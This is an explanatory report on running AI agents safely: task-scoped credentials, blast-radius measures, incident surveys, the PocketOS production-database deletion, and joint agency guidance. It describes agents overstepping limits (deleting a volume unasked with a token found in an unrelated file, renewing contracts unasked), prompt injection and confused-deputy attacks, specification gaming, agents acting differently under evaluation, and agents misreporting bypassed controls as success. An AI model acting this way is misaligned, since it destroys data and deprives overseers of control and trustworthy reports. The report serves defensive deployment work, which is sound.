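# Running AI agents on an organisation's own systems: containment, monitoring of whole runs, reconstruction after failures, and supplier risk

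## What an organisation takes on when it runs AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work towards a goal, choosing each step itself based on the result of the previous one. It can produce text for a person to read, as a chatbot does, but it can also open files, run commands, change records and write to people outside the organisation. Businesses and public bodies have begun to run agents on their own systems, under their own accounts and keys. An organisation that does so is the agent's deployer and is responsible for what the agent does. The company that develops or serves the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is the model supplier.

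The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, lists an agent's parts as a language model, external tools, external data sources, a memory and a planning workflow. Some agents also start other agents and give them parts of the job. The agencies say agents differ from earlier systems partly in that they can work towards a goal that nobody has fully specified. This ability is much of the reason to buy an agent, but it also means that the deployer cannot list in advance every action the agent will take.

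### One invoice, step by step

For example, a finance clerk might ask an agent to process the supplier invoices that managers approved this morning. The request goes first to the harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. The harness combines the deployer's standing instructions, the clerk's request and a description of each available tool (read a file, look up a purchase order, submit a payment) into one long text. It sends this text to the model, which often runs in its supplier's data centre, so the contents of the invoices may leave the deployer's network at this point.

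The model only produces text, so it cannot open or pay anything by itself. When its text contains a tool call, which is a request to use one tool with particular inputs, the harness carries out the call in the runtime. The runtime is the laptop, server or container where the agent's actions take place. If the first call is to read an invoice, the harness adds the invoice's contents to the text, and the model processes the longer text. It might then produce a call to fetch the matching purchase order and, a few rounds later, a call to make a payment.

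The payment system accepts that request only if a valid credential comes with it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, recommends a task-scoped credential. Under this arrangement, the clerk's request creates a token for this one task, tied to the clerk and to the runtime. The harness exchanges the token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one action, and the credential never enters the text that the model reads. Task-scoped credentials apply the older rule of least privilege, under which each user or program gets only the access its task needs.

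ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports on a survey commissioned by Aembit, which sells access management for software. Nearly three-quarters of respondents said agents often receive more access than they need, and just over half said agents at least occasionally inherit access meant for people or other systems.

After the payment goes through, the payment system returns a reference number, the harness adds it to the text, and the model writes the clerk a short summary. The whole sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results is called the run's trajectory, and the harness's written record of it is called the transcript.

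### An employee, a program and an agent meet the same renewal

OpenAI's guide uses an invoice agent to show where such a run can go wrong. Partway through its work, the agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to expire, and invoice processing depends on that service.

An employee who finds that a subscription needs renewing recognises a new commitment and takes it to someone who has authority to decide. Conventional software stops because no rule covers the case. An agent may infer that renewing the subscription supports its task, and try to pay. The payment can pass every technical check if the vendor is on the approved list and the price is below the payment limit. But renewal means signing a contract on the company's behalf, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI's test is whether the renewal belongs to the task the agent was given, which the payment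 system cannot determine from a valid credential and a permitted amount.

Employees in a hurry sometimes overstep too, for example by renewing things on the company card, but an organisation can count on most of its staff to know roughly where their job ends. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security firm NormCyber, says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an agent "doesn't reliably understand the boundaries a human employee would take for granted". Agents also act at the speed of software, so a wrong inference can lead to many completed actions before anyone checks.

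A policy on who may approve what is enough to control the employee, and fixed validation rules are enough to control the program. For the agent, OpenAI recommends limiting its authority to the task and adding an approval step that it does not control. Routine invoices go through, but a person must approve any new commitment.

### Who operates what

Where those controls are located depends on who runs each part of the agent. OpenAI distinguishes agents that the customer manages from those that a supplier's platform manages, and describes hybrids in which one task runs partly in each environment.

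| Set-up | What the deployer operates or decides | What the supplier operates |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer runs the agent | The runtime, the credentials, the access rules and, as a rule, the harness | The model, and the processing of whatever data the harness sends to it |
| The supplier's platform runs the agent | Who may start the agent, which data and applications it reaches, how much authority it has, when a person must approve | The harness, the infrastructure, the separation between customers, the protection of any credentials the platform stores |
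| Hybrid | Connectors and gateways inside its own network, and the permissions on them | The model and, in many cases, a remote harness that sends requests to those connectors |

A deployer that runs the invoice agent on its own server can block the server's access to most of the internet and keep a full transcript, but it still sends invoice text to the supplier. If the agent runs on the supplier's platform instead, the deployer has less to build but depends on the settings and logs the platform offers. OpenAI acknowledges that customers may be unable to see into parts of such a system, and advises security teams to find out what evidence the supplier can produce.

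In a hybrid set-up, the deployer must secure any gateway inside its own network, even when the requests passing through it come from an agent on the supplier's servers. Isolating the agent also requires someone to configure a sandbox, an environment that limits the files, processes and networks the agent can reach, because a harness does not provide isolation by itself.

Under OpenAI's guide, whoever deploys an agent is responsible for the outcome. Suppliers have an interest in that position, but people outside the model companies also hold it. Evgeny Zaretskov, chief security officer of the software group SOFTSWISS, told ITPro that the company using an agent selected the system, connected it and decided how much authority to give it. This argument is persuasive for permissions the deployer set, but much weaker for a fault in a component the deployer could neither inspect nor configure. OpenAI's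 own division of duties often makes the platform responsible for separation between customers, for example.

### Mistakes, manipulation and crossed limits

Agents cause harm for different reasons, and the reason affects which remedy will work.

The simplest risk is that an agent makes a mistake. The invoice agent might read a credit note as a bill and pay it, or renew the signing service because no instruction addressed renewals. Some mistakes come from taking a goal too literally. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they cause restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, where an agent meets the stated goal but defeats its purpose. Mistakes can do serious damage. At PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, an agent ran into mismatched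 credentials during a routine job and deleted the production database and its backups, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*

Somebody may also manipulate the agent, usually through prompt injection, in which a document, web page or tool result contains text that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. This is possible because the harness feeds the model everything as text in the same stream, so the body of an invoice can influence the next step as directly as the clerk's request. An attacker who can send the company an invoice can therefore try to give instructions to its agent. The agencies describe phishing emails designed to get agents that monitor a mailbox to download malware.

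An attacker who gets an agent to act on harmful text gains whatever access the agent has. Security specialists have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a trusted program with many rights to act for them. The logs show a legitimate agent doing something its permissions allow, which delays detection. If the agent keeps memory between runs, the harmful text can also affect later tasks, including other users' tasks.

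In other cases an agent knowingly crosses a limit to finish its task. Suppose the invoice agent's instructions do forbid new contracts, the signing service lapses, and the agent finds another way to pay for it. "Knowingly" here means the transcript shows that the limit was in the agent's context, that its later steps took account of the limit, and that it went ahead anyway. The word implies nothing about an inner life. The agencies warn that agents built on language models may bypass system-level instructions to reach an objective. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, tells ITPro that the risk goes up dramatically when someone gives an agent a long-running task with difficult goals and walks away. Cragg adds that an agent that has bypassed a control will sometimes report that the task went fine.

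Clearer instructions help most against mistakes. They do less against prompt injection, because the attacker writes instructions too, and they are not enough on their own for an agent that has already overstepped an instruction. Training by the supplier can make all three problems rarer. Korman thinks it does, but he compares relying on it to running a company whose whole plan against insider threats is to hire nice people.

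A limit enforced by the payment system blocks a payment that exceeds it, whatever caused the agent to request it. Afterwards, the deployer's response depends on the cause. If the agent made a mistake, the task description needs improving. If the cause was an injection, there is an attacker to find. If the agent knowingly crossed a limit, the deployer will have to raise questions about the model with its supplier.

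### Reachable surface, blast radius and completed effect

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing deployments. They are easy to mix up, so the example below applies all three to the invoice agent, using invented figures.

An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. For the invoice agent, this might include every supplier record, a shared mailbox, the payment system and any internet address the runtime can reach. Combinations also matter, because an agent that can both read confidential records and send email could leak those records. The surface can also grow without anyone at the deployer choosing to expand it, for example when an update to a read-only connector adds the ability to write.

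The effective blast radius is the harm an agent can still do with all enforced controls in place. Suppose the payment system rejects any payment above £5,000 and any payee not already on file. Suppose also that an egress control, a rule on which outside destinations the runtime can contact, blocks everything except the bank and the mail server. The agent can still overpay known suppliers by up to £5,000 at a time and email confidential records to the wrong person. Forbidding large payments in the agent's instructions would not have reduced the blast radius, because nothing enforces those instructions.

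The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome an agent can cause before a person or system outside its control must make a new decision. If the payment system halts after every twenty payments until a finance officer has reviewed them, the most the agent can wrongly pay out is 20 × £5,000, or £100,000. A review after every five payments reduces that to £25,000 without changing what the agent can access. If the agent can send email without review, the worst outcome could well be a disclosure rather than a financial loss, and no one can reverse a disclosure.

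OpenAI makes a related point with an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply goes out restricts what the agent can send in replies. But the agent has already read the sensitive records by then, and the approval step doesn't prevent it from disclosing them through any other permitted path that could carry them out.

### How many organisations run agents, and how many report trouble

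Official statistics suggest that most UK firms do not yet run AI agents. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used AI of any kind in June 2026, and only a tenth of those described their use as extensive.

Most figures on agents specifically come from companies with a stake in the results. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises firms on adopting AI. The survey drew 1,719 respondents in May and June 2026. Among those at organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey's figures and the official ones measure different things. ONS notes that surveys of senior executives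 tend to produce higher estimates of AI use than surveys that count direct use by workers or departments.

Estimates of incidents vary even more. The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, ran two surveys of IT and security professionals a few months apart. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 47% of 445 respondents surveyed in September and November 2025 had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a figure of 65% among 418 respondents surveyed in January 2026. Zenity paid for the first survey and Token Security for the second. Both companies sell security for agents, and each helped write the questionnaire for the survey it funded. The difference is weak evidence of a rise, since the questions and the respondents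 were not the same.

The highest figure comes from the security vendor Trellix, which surveyed 600 chief information security officers. At 95% of their companies, an agent or other autonomous system had a link to an insider incident in the past twelve months. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) notes that this figure includes any link, however minor. In the same survey, AI or autonomous systems accounted for an average of 28% of insider incidents, careless or accidental acts by employees and other trusted users for 43%, and deliberate abuse by those people for 29%. Together, the surveys make it likely that incidents are common among organisations that use agents heavily. They provide little evidence about how often an agent does serious damage, and none about the rate per agent or per run.

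### Four tasks, and the habit of approving each action

An organisation that runs AI agents takes on four tasks. It has to contain each agent by limiting what the agent can reach and complete. It has to monitor each run from start to finish, while the run is under way. After a failure, it has to reconstruct what happened from logs that the agent could not alter, because the agent's own summary may be wrong. It also has to assess the supplier, because it depends on the supplier's model but does not control it.

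Few organisations seem well prepared to stop or trace their agents. Salt Labs, part of a company that sells security for agents, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals. ITPro reports that only 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that began to behave unexpectedly in production, and 12.5% could consistently trace an agent's complete path from instruction to outcome.

Most organisations have human approval in place. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January 2026 survey, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had a person review riskier actions, while another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks. Only 13% reported fully autonomous operation. When an agent went beyond its scope, 38% required human approval for the action and 11% blocked it automatically.

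Approval became the default partly because companies already require a second signature on large payments, and an agent's payment fits into the same procedure. The deployer can add approval without predicting what the agent will try or rebuilding its systems around task-scoped credentials. Approval also provides the independent decision that caps the maximum completed effect, and it identifies who allowed the action. Practitioners and suppliers both recommend it for actions with lasting consequences. Cragg lists deletions, payments, access changes and external communications, and OpenAI's checklist is similar. But someone who judges each action separately can miss a fraud spread across twenty payments that all look ordinary.

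## An agent that deleted a company's production database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a cloud provider, on a volume (a unit of storage, much like a disk). The agent deleted the volume with a single tool call, which did not have to go through an approval step.

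### From a routine task to a deleted volume

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, posted on X the next day. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

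To do that, it needed an API token, a key that lets one program send commands to another service. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every operation, including deletion. The agent sent one request naming the volume, and the deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the backups, because Railway stored them on the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could still restore was three months old.

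On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms, his customers, rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Crane announced on the Sunday that the data had been recovered, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News. Cooper told ABC that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, but by the time they connected PocketOS had waited about two days. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer had all its data back. Tom's Hardware's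 *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". The three months of bookings that early reports counted as lost were therefore missing for a weekend.

The deletion probably happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote on Saturday that it happened "yesterday afternoon", and he calls 23 April the day before the deletion. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also gives 24 April. Leib calls the Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday.

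Crane says the tool was Cursor, a coding product made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That would make PocketOS the deployer, Cursor the supplier of the harness and Anthropic the supplier of the model. Railway confirms that an AI agent sent the request with a token stored on the user's machine, but its account does not name the agent. ABC asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and reported no answer from either, so Crane is the only source for the identification. He has since given some evidence for it in a recorded interview, linked from ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*, in which he goes through the Cursor session log on screen.

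The log is better evidence than the agent's own explanation, which made the story famous. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it produced what he called a written confession, saying that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken every principle it was given. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. Futurism also cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis.

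Even taken at face value, the confession describes a mistake more than a knowing breach. One rule it quoted was never to guess, and that rule applied. Another forbade destructive commands in git, the tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, and the agent drew the comparison only afterwards. Only the transcript could show that the agent knew it was breaking a rule at the time.

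### Four missing limits

The token gave the agent more authority than the domain work needed. Crane complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", valid for everything. Abdelwahab's account partly contradicts him. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a customer could limit a project token to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account.

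Crane's claim about operations is better supported. Abdelwahab describes tokens that differ in how much of an account they cover, and he mentions none that can change domains but not delete storage. Only Railway's separate sign-in method for outside apps has finer permissions. If the agent's key had been valid only for domain changes, Railway would have refused the deletion request. A task-scoped credential would also have expired once the domain work was done.

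PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the token worked in both staging and production. Separating test from production protects live data if the test runtime has only test keys, because a request naming a production volume then fails whatever the agent believes about that volume. A project token restricted to staging would have provided this protection. The protection is lost once a production key is in a file the agent can read, which is one reason to run coding agents in a sandbox.

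The deletion also required no confirmation from anyone outside the agent's reach. Railway had already built such a check for people who used its dashboard. Abdelwahab describes it in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. The server checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second login factor if the user has set one up. It then marks the volume for deletion, emails the administrators and waits 48 hours, during which any of them can cancel. The API route the agent used had no such delay.

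Railway knew about the difference between API and dashboard deletion eleven days before PocketOS lost its database. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee told the customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or confirming by text message or email. Typing the name would not help much, because an agent can easily do that too. A code sent to a person's phone would work. An email would work if the agent had no access to the mailbox, but many agents do have access.

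The last gap was in the backups. A copy on the same volume lets a developer undo a faulty change to the data, so Crane exaggerates when he writes that it protects against nothing that matters. But the copy is useless once someone deletes the volume. An independent backup is stored in another account, and the agent's runtime never holds the key to it. Ideally, the key that writes new copies cannot delete old ones.

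Railway did keep independent copies, which it calls disaster backups, at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. Nothing in Crane's post suggests he knew of them, and the deletion also made PocketOS's backups appear unavailable in Railway's interface. Abdelwahab does not make clear which copies his team used. Either way, PocketOS got its data back because Railway's staff decided to restore it, not through any recovery plan of its own.

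Within days Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, and began delaying the deletion of backups too. Some customers also took their own precautions. When the user sungkhum asked on Railway's forum, "Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?", another user replied that they had added another backup to their project after reading Crane's post.

### The worst case under different permissions

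The table uses invented figures to compare these limits by the largest effect the agent could complete under each. Suppose a rental software company records 200 bookings a day. Loading a backup takes 4 hours, and re-entering one lost booking from payment records takes 3 minutes. If a deletion is still pending, an administrator notices after an hour and needs half an hour to reverse it. In every row, the agent sends the same deletion request, using the most powerful key it can find.

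| Set-up | Production bookings lost | Time until service returns | Staff time to re-enter bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original permissions: one key deletes data and backups, and the newest other copy is 90 days old | 18,000 | 4 hours | 900 hours |
| Separated environments: only a staging key is within reach | 0 | No interruption (2 hours to rebuild staging) | 0 |
| Delayed deletion, cancelled in time | 0 | 1.5 hours | 0 |
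| Independent backup every night | Up to 200 | 4 hours | Up to 10 hours |

Under the original permissions, the company loses 18,000 bookings (90 days at 200 a day), which take 900 hours to re-enter at 3 minutes each. The software is running again after 4 hours, but three months of records are missing. A nightly backup limits the loss to at most one day of records.

Separated environments give the best result in the table, but only if the agent can't find a production key, and at PocketOS it could. If the agent does find one, the result is the same as in the first row unless the company has another safeguard.

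Delayed deletion also depends on a person, but unlike with an approval request, the deletion goes ahead if nobody responds, with the same loss of 18,000 bookings. A 48-hour window that opens on a Friday afternoon closes on Sunday afternoon. The outage would probably raise the alarm sooner, because the volume freezes at once, as Railway's *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* explains, and stays frozen until an administrator uses the emailed restoration link. An agent apparently cannot speed up the deletion. Railway's *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), an automated support reply from August, told a customer who wanted a volume deleted that nobody could shorten the window.

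The nightly backup covers more kinds of accident than the delay on deleting volumes, although it looks weaker in the table. An agent with a database login can empty the database's tables without deleting the volume, and the delay wouldn't prevent that. With all three safeguards in place, a company whose production key leaks loses an hour and a half of service if someone cancels the deletion, or a day of bookings if nobody does.

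### Who was to blame

Crane called the incident a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a backup failure, and put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility. He based his case against Cursor on its marketing. Cursor's documentation advertises guardrails that can stop tool calls that might destroy production environments, and its guidance recommends human approval for privileged operations. Crane also listed earlier complaints. In one from December 2025, an agent deleted files after the user told it to stop, and a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug.

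PocketOS had paid for a leading model and written safety rules into its project settings, which Crane argues is exactly what such vendors tell developers to do. But he does not say whether he had set Cursor to ask before it ran commands. If he had, the product failed at its stated job, but much of his complaint would not hold if he had switched the prompts off. Cursor could presumably confirm which setting was in use, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

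Railway's two spokesmen emphasised different causes. Cooper told ABC that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old endpoint (an address where the API takes requests) that lacked the delay. Abdelwahab conceded more, writing that the right scope existed but Railway's process for creating tokens did not make clear which scope to pick, and that the easiest path gave the customer more access than the work required.

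Much of the public blamed Crane. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), reported that online opinion had gone against him, and Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* also reports social media criticism of him.

It is more useful to divide the blame by what each party could have changed. PocketOS left a live key in a file on a machine where an agent was working, and it had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. The missing copy is the hardest part to excuse, because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, as Crane points out. The companies share responsibility for the token, since Crane chose it and Railway admits that the choice was unclear. Only Railway could add a delay to its API, and it did so within days, once the story had spread. Under OpenAI's rule that the deployer answers for the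 outcome, PocketOS still owed its customers their bookings, whoever else was at fault. Crane told ABC, "I thought we were protected", and said he would go on using AI every day.

### An old failure with a new trigger

Many specialists would treat the incident as an ordinary access control failure. *Claude deletes a company*, a podcast episode about backups, argues that the main problems were backup design, credential management and least privilege. It points to a key stored in a plain text file, elevated permissions that never expired, and backups kept on the same volume as the data. The speakers hold the model responsible for breaking its instructions, but think it should never have had the access.

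This view has considerable merit. Railway's API handled the agent's request exactly as it would have handled one from a deployment script, and a careless contractor with the same token could have done the same harm. Every remedy in the table existed before AI agents did, so a deployer has no reason to wait for a new kind of AI safeguard before moving its backups.

Abdelwahab replies that agents use such access differently. A deployment script that holds an all-powerful token deletes a volume only if a programmer has written that step into it. No one had written such a step at PocketOS, but the agent treated deletion as a reasonable way to help fix something unrelated, then searched for a token that would let it proceed. An unused permission was a modest risk when only scripts could reach it, because no script would try it. Once an agent can read the file containing the token, it might try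 any operation the token allows.

He overstates two points. He writes that people who make a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going. That may be true in general, but no published account describes the PocketOS agent making things worse after the deletion. He also promotes Railway's own connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, claiming that these limits mean an agent cannot go rogue. A fixed set of tools limits what an agent can do, but the agent can still choose the wrong tool.

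Poor access control explains the size of the loss, and it is the part a deployer can fix. Agents make it more likely that broad keys and shared backups that caused no harm for years will lead to a loss, though one case cannot show how much more likely.

In an earlier case, in July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a browser-based software development company, reportedly deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the agent then apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part" and that Replit's chief executive responded. Because of the freeze, the Replit case looks more like an agent crossing a limit than the PocketOS case does. In both cases, the agent had been told to be careful but still had the power to delete live data.

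The problem has continued with newer models. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test one and destroyed it, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer's backups saved only part of the data.

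## What six cyber security agencies tell organisations to do

A week after an agent deleted PocketOS's database, six government agencies published joint advice on running agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, dated 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies had probably finished it before the deletion, but it warns against much of what went wrong at PocketOS, including broad permissions and long-lived keys.

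The agencies address governments, critical infrastructure operators and companies that build, sell or run AI agents. Their document, which NSA (2026) calls a Cybersecurity Information Sheet, is advice and has no legal force of its own, though laws may still require an organisation to protect the data involved. According to its disclaimer, the material is general and not legal advice, and the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

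### Five groups of risk

The agencies sort the risks into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability, and they illustrate each group with an invented scenario.

Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job needs. For example, a calendar assistant might be able to read everyone's meetings when it only needs to read those of the person asking.

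Design and configuration risks come from choices made before the agent starts work. In the scenario, a company's agent sorts support tickets and looks up customer accounts. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without reviewing what it can access. An attacker takes over the component and uses it to reach account-management functions. Because the company's agents are poorly isolated from one another, the attacker then moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

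Behaviour risks cover agents that act in ways nobody wanted, through specification gaming, misread instructions or deception. The agencies' example is an agent that installs software patches and can write almost anywhere on the company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. This is really a privilege problem, because the agent followed its instructions and the fault is that someone outside the IT group could give them. A better example is the agencies' warning that agents may behave differently under evaluation, which weakens any test a deployer runs before launch.

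Structural risks come from connecting many agents and tools, and can lead to failures that no single bug explains. For example, planning, retrieval and execution agents might pass vague subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Parts of the system start to fail, one agent makes up a result, and the next treats it as fact. An agent then picks a malicious tool, whose output carries harmful instructions to the other agents.

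In the accountability scenario, several agents share the work of approving a payment that turns out to be wrong. Each log covers only part of the decision, so the organisation can't tell which component or design choice caused the error.

### The procurement agent and the confused deputy

An organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and write to vendors. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them.

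An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, such as one that looks up delivery dates. The tool can't approve anything, but the attacker can use its output for a prompt injection that requests a contract change or a payment. The agent submits the request with its own credentials. The finance system confirms that this agent may approve payments, and pays without raising an alert.

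The agent is the confused deputy here because it uses its own authority to act on a request without identifying who the request came from. The finance system adds to the problem by checking only the agent's authority, not that of whoever made the original request.

One remedy is to check both. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends that an agent working for one person should have its own identity and also carry that person's identity with each request. It can then do only what both are allowed to do:

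permitted actions = (actions the agent may take) ∩ (actions the requester may take)

If the agent may approve up to £50,000 and a junior buyer up to £500, a buyer who persuades the agent to approve £20,000 is still refused, because the buyer's own limit also applies. The same rule would have protected the firewall logs from the insider. Thakker rules out letting the agent use the person's login, because nobody could then tell the agent's actions from the person's.

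The rule would not stop the payment if the finance director started the run, because a request planted by the compromised tool would carry the director's identity. It also can't limit an agent that does a standing job for the business, because that agent has no individual requester. Thakker would give that kind of agent narrow permissions of its own. His ticket-sorting agent can read the queue but can change only labels and routing. The procurement agent in the scenario works autonomously, so it needs narrow permissions too. For instance, it could draft a contract change and leave someone else to put it into effect.

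The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reached a similar view in October 2026, when it published ten design tenets for agent identity. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, four of them are needed together to stop a confused deputy. Delegation ties the agent's authority to whoever gave it, and least privilege limits that authority. Policy separation keeps the rules on what the agent may do separate from the model's decisions about what to try. Deterministic access decisions give the same answer to the same request, however persuasively an attacker words it.

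### Why a permission goes stale

In the support-ticket scenario, the system sets the agent's permissions at start-up and stores that decision. If the attacker later takes over the scheduling component, the stored decision still applies. The agencies call this a stale "allow" decision.

The facts that justify a permission can change during a run. For example, the employee who started the agent may lose the right to see an account, or the task may end. Agents also choose their steps as they go, so nobody can judge a request to open a particular customer's account before the agent makes it.

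The agencies recommend a central policy decision point, a service that approves or refuses each request while the agent is running. Suppose the support agent tries to change a customer's email address. A gateway between the agent and the account system sends the service the agent's identity, the action, the customer's account number and the ticket number. The service checks that the agent is still authorised, the ticket is still open and the ticket concerns this customer. If so, the gateway obtains a credential for that one change. If the hijacked component requests another customer's account, the service refuses because no open ticket matches. For privileged calls, the agencies also want the agent to prove its identity again with a cryptographic key.

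This is hard to set up because the account system has to accept permissions as narrow as a single change, which many older applications can't do. In PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, Pankit Desai, chief executive of the security company Sequretek, says these applications' service accounts may allow broad access because they date from a different way of working. Every agent also depends on the decision service, so if the deployer follows the agencies' advice to fail safely, an outage there stops all the agents.

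Checking an agent's access more often doesn't fix an access rule that is too broad. Railway could have rechecked PocketOS's token before every request and would still have allowed the deletion. Frequent checks also don't show whether the run as a whole still serves its purpose. A reader commenting on NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about agent identity, points out that each authorisation can be valid while the agent drifts away from the authority it originally received. Detecting that drift requires monitoring the whole run.

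### Advice from design to operation

The agencies divide their advice into four stages and say whom each stage mainly concerns.

| Stage | Main audience | Advice that matters most to a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own identity and keys, keep a registry of agents, and build in points where a person can interrupt |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Test the agent against attacks, allow only approved tools, and prevent agents from changing their own permissions |
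| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Expand access in phases, isolate agents from one another, and decide who owns the risk |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Issue credentials only when the agent needs them, require human approval for high-impact actions, and monitor continuously |

An organisation that buys a finished agent cannot carry out most of the measures in the first two rows itself. The agencies suggest using them to choose a product, for example by asking a vendor whether each agent gets its own identity.

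**The inventory.** An organisation can't limit agents it doesn't know about, and the Cloud Security Alliance's January 2026 survey found unknown agents at 82% of enterprises. Desai says this is because companies track employees from hiring to departure but have no such process for agents, which a developer can create inside an application in under a minute. A TechRadar column by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, recommends recording each agent's owner, its access and the model it runs on.

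The agencies also want systems to refuse any agent or key missing from the registry, and operators to compare the registry periodically with the agents actually running. This only works if agents have their own identities. NIST reports that people commonly run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, and a system can't refuse such an agent without also refusing the employee.

**Staged adoption.** The deployer should give an agent limited access at first, allow it more independence as its record justifies, and withdraw access after failures. An invoice agent might begin by matching invoices to purchase orders, then prepare payments for a clerk, and only later submit small payments itself.

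The guidance gives no figure for how much success justifies the next stage. By a rough statistical rule, if an agent completes *n* independent tasks without a serious error, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 300 clean invoices, the agent might still make a serious error on one in a hundred, and ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean invoices. Even 3,000 would be weak evidence that the agent can resist prompt injection, because an attacker's invoice is not a random sample of the usual ones.

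**Human approval.** The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. An agent that treats renewing a subscription as part of its job would renew it without asking. The agencies give system resets, deletion of critical records and outgoing network traffic as examples of actions that need review. A person should also review requests to delete logs before they are carried out.

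People could not feasibly review all such traffic from a coding agent that downloads software packages all day. NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" by reflex. It compares this to an attack in which a criminal with a stolen password sends login prompts until the victim approves one. As an alternative, it mentions a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves in advance. A deployer could also require approval only for destinations the agent has not contacted before.

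Appendix A lists what an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents. The list includes least privilege, credentials that expire when the job ends, and removal of any extra rights granted for a subtask once that subtask is finished. The organisation should also have strong authentication, a sandboxed environment, control of outside components and an incident plan that staff have practised.

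Very little of this advice is specific to AI. PocketOS would have failed to meet it just by using a long-lived token. One recommendation is nearly impossible for any organisation using a language model to follow, because it would allow only components that the system's owner "fully understands", and the same guidance describes agents' decision-making as opaque.

### The limit to low-risk tasks

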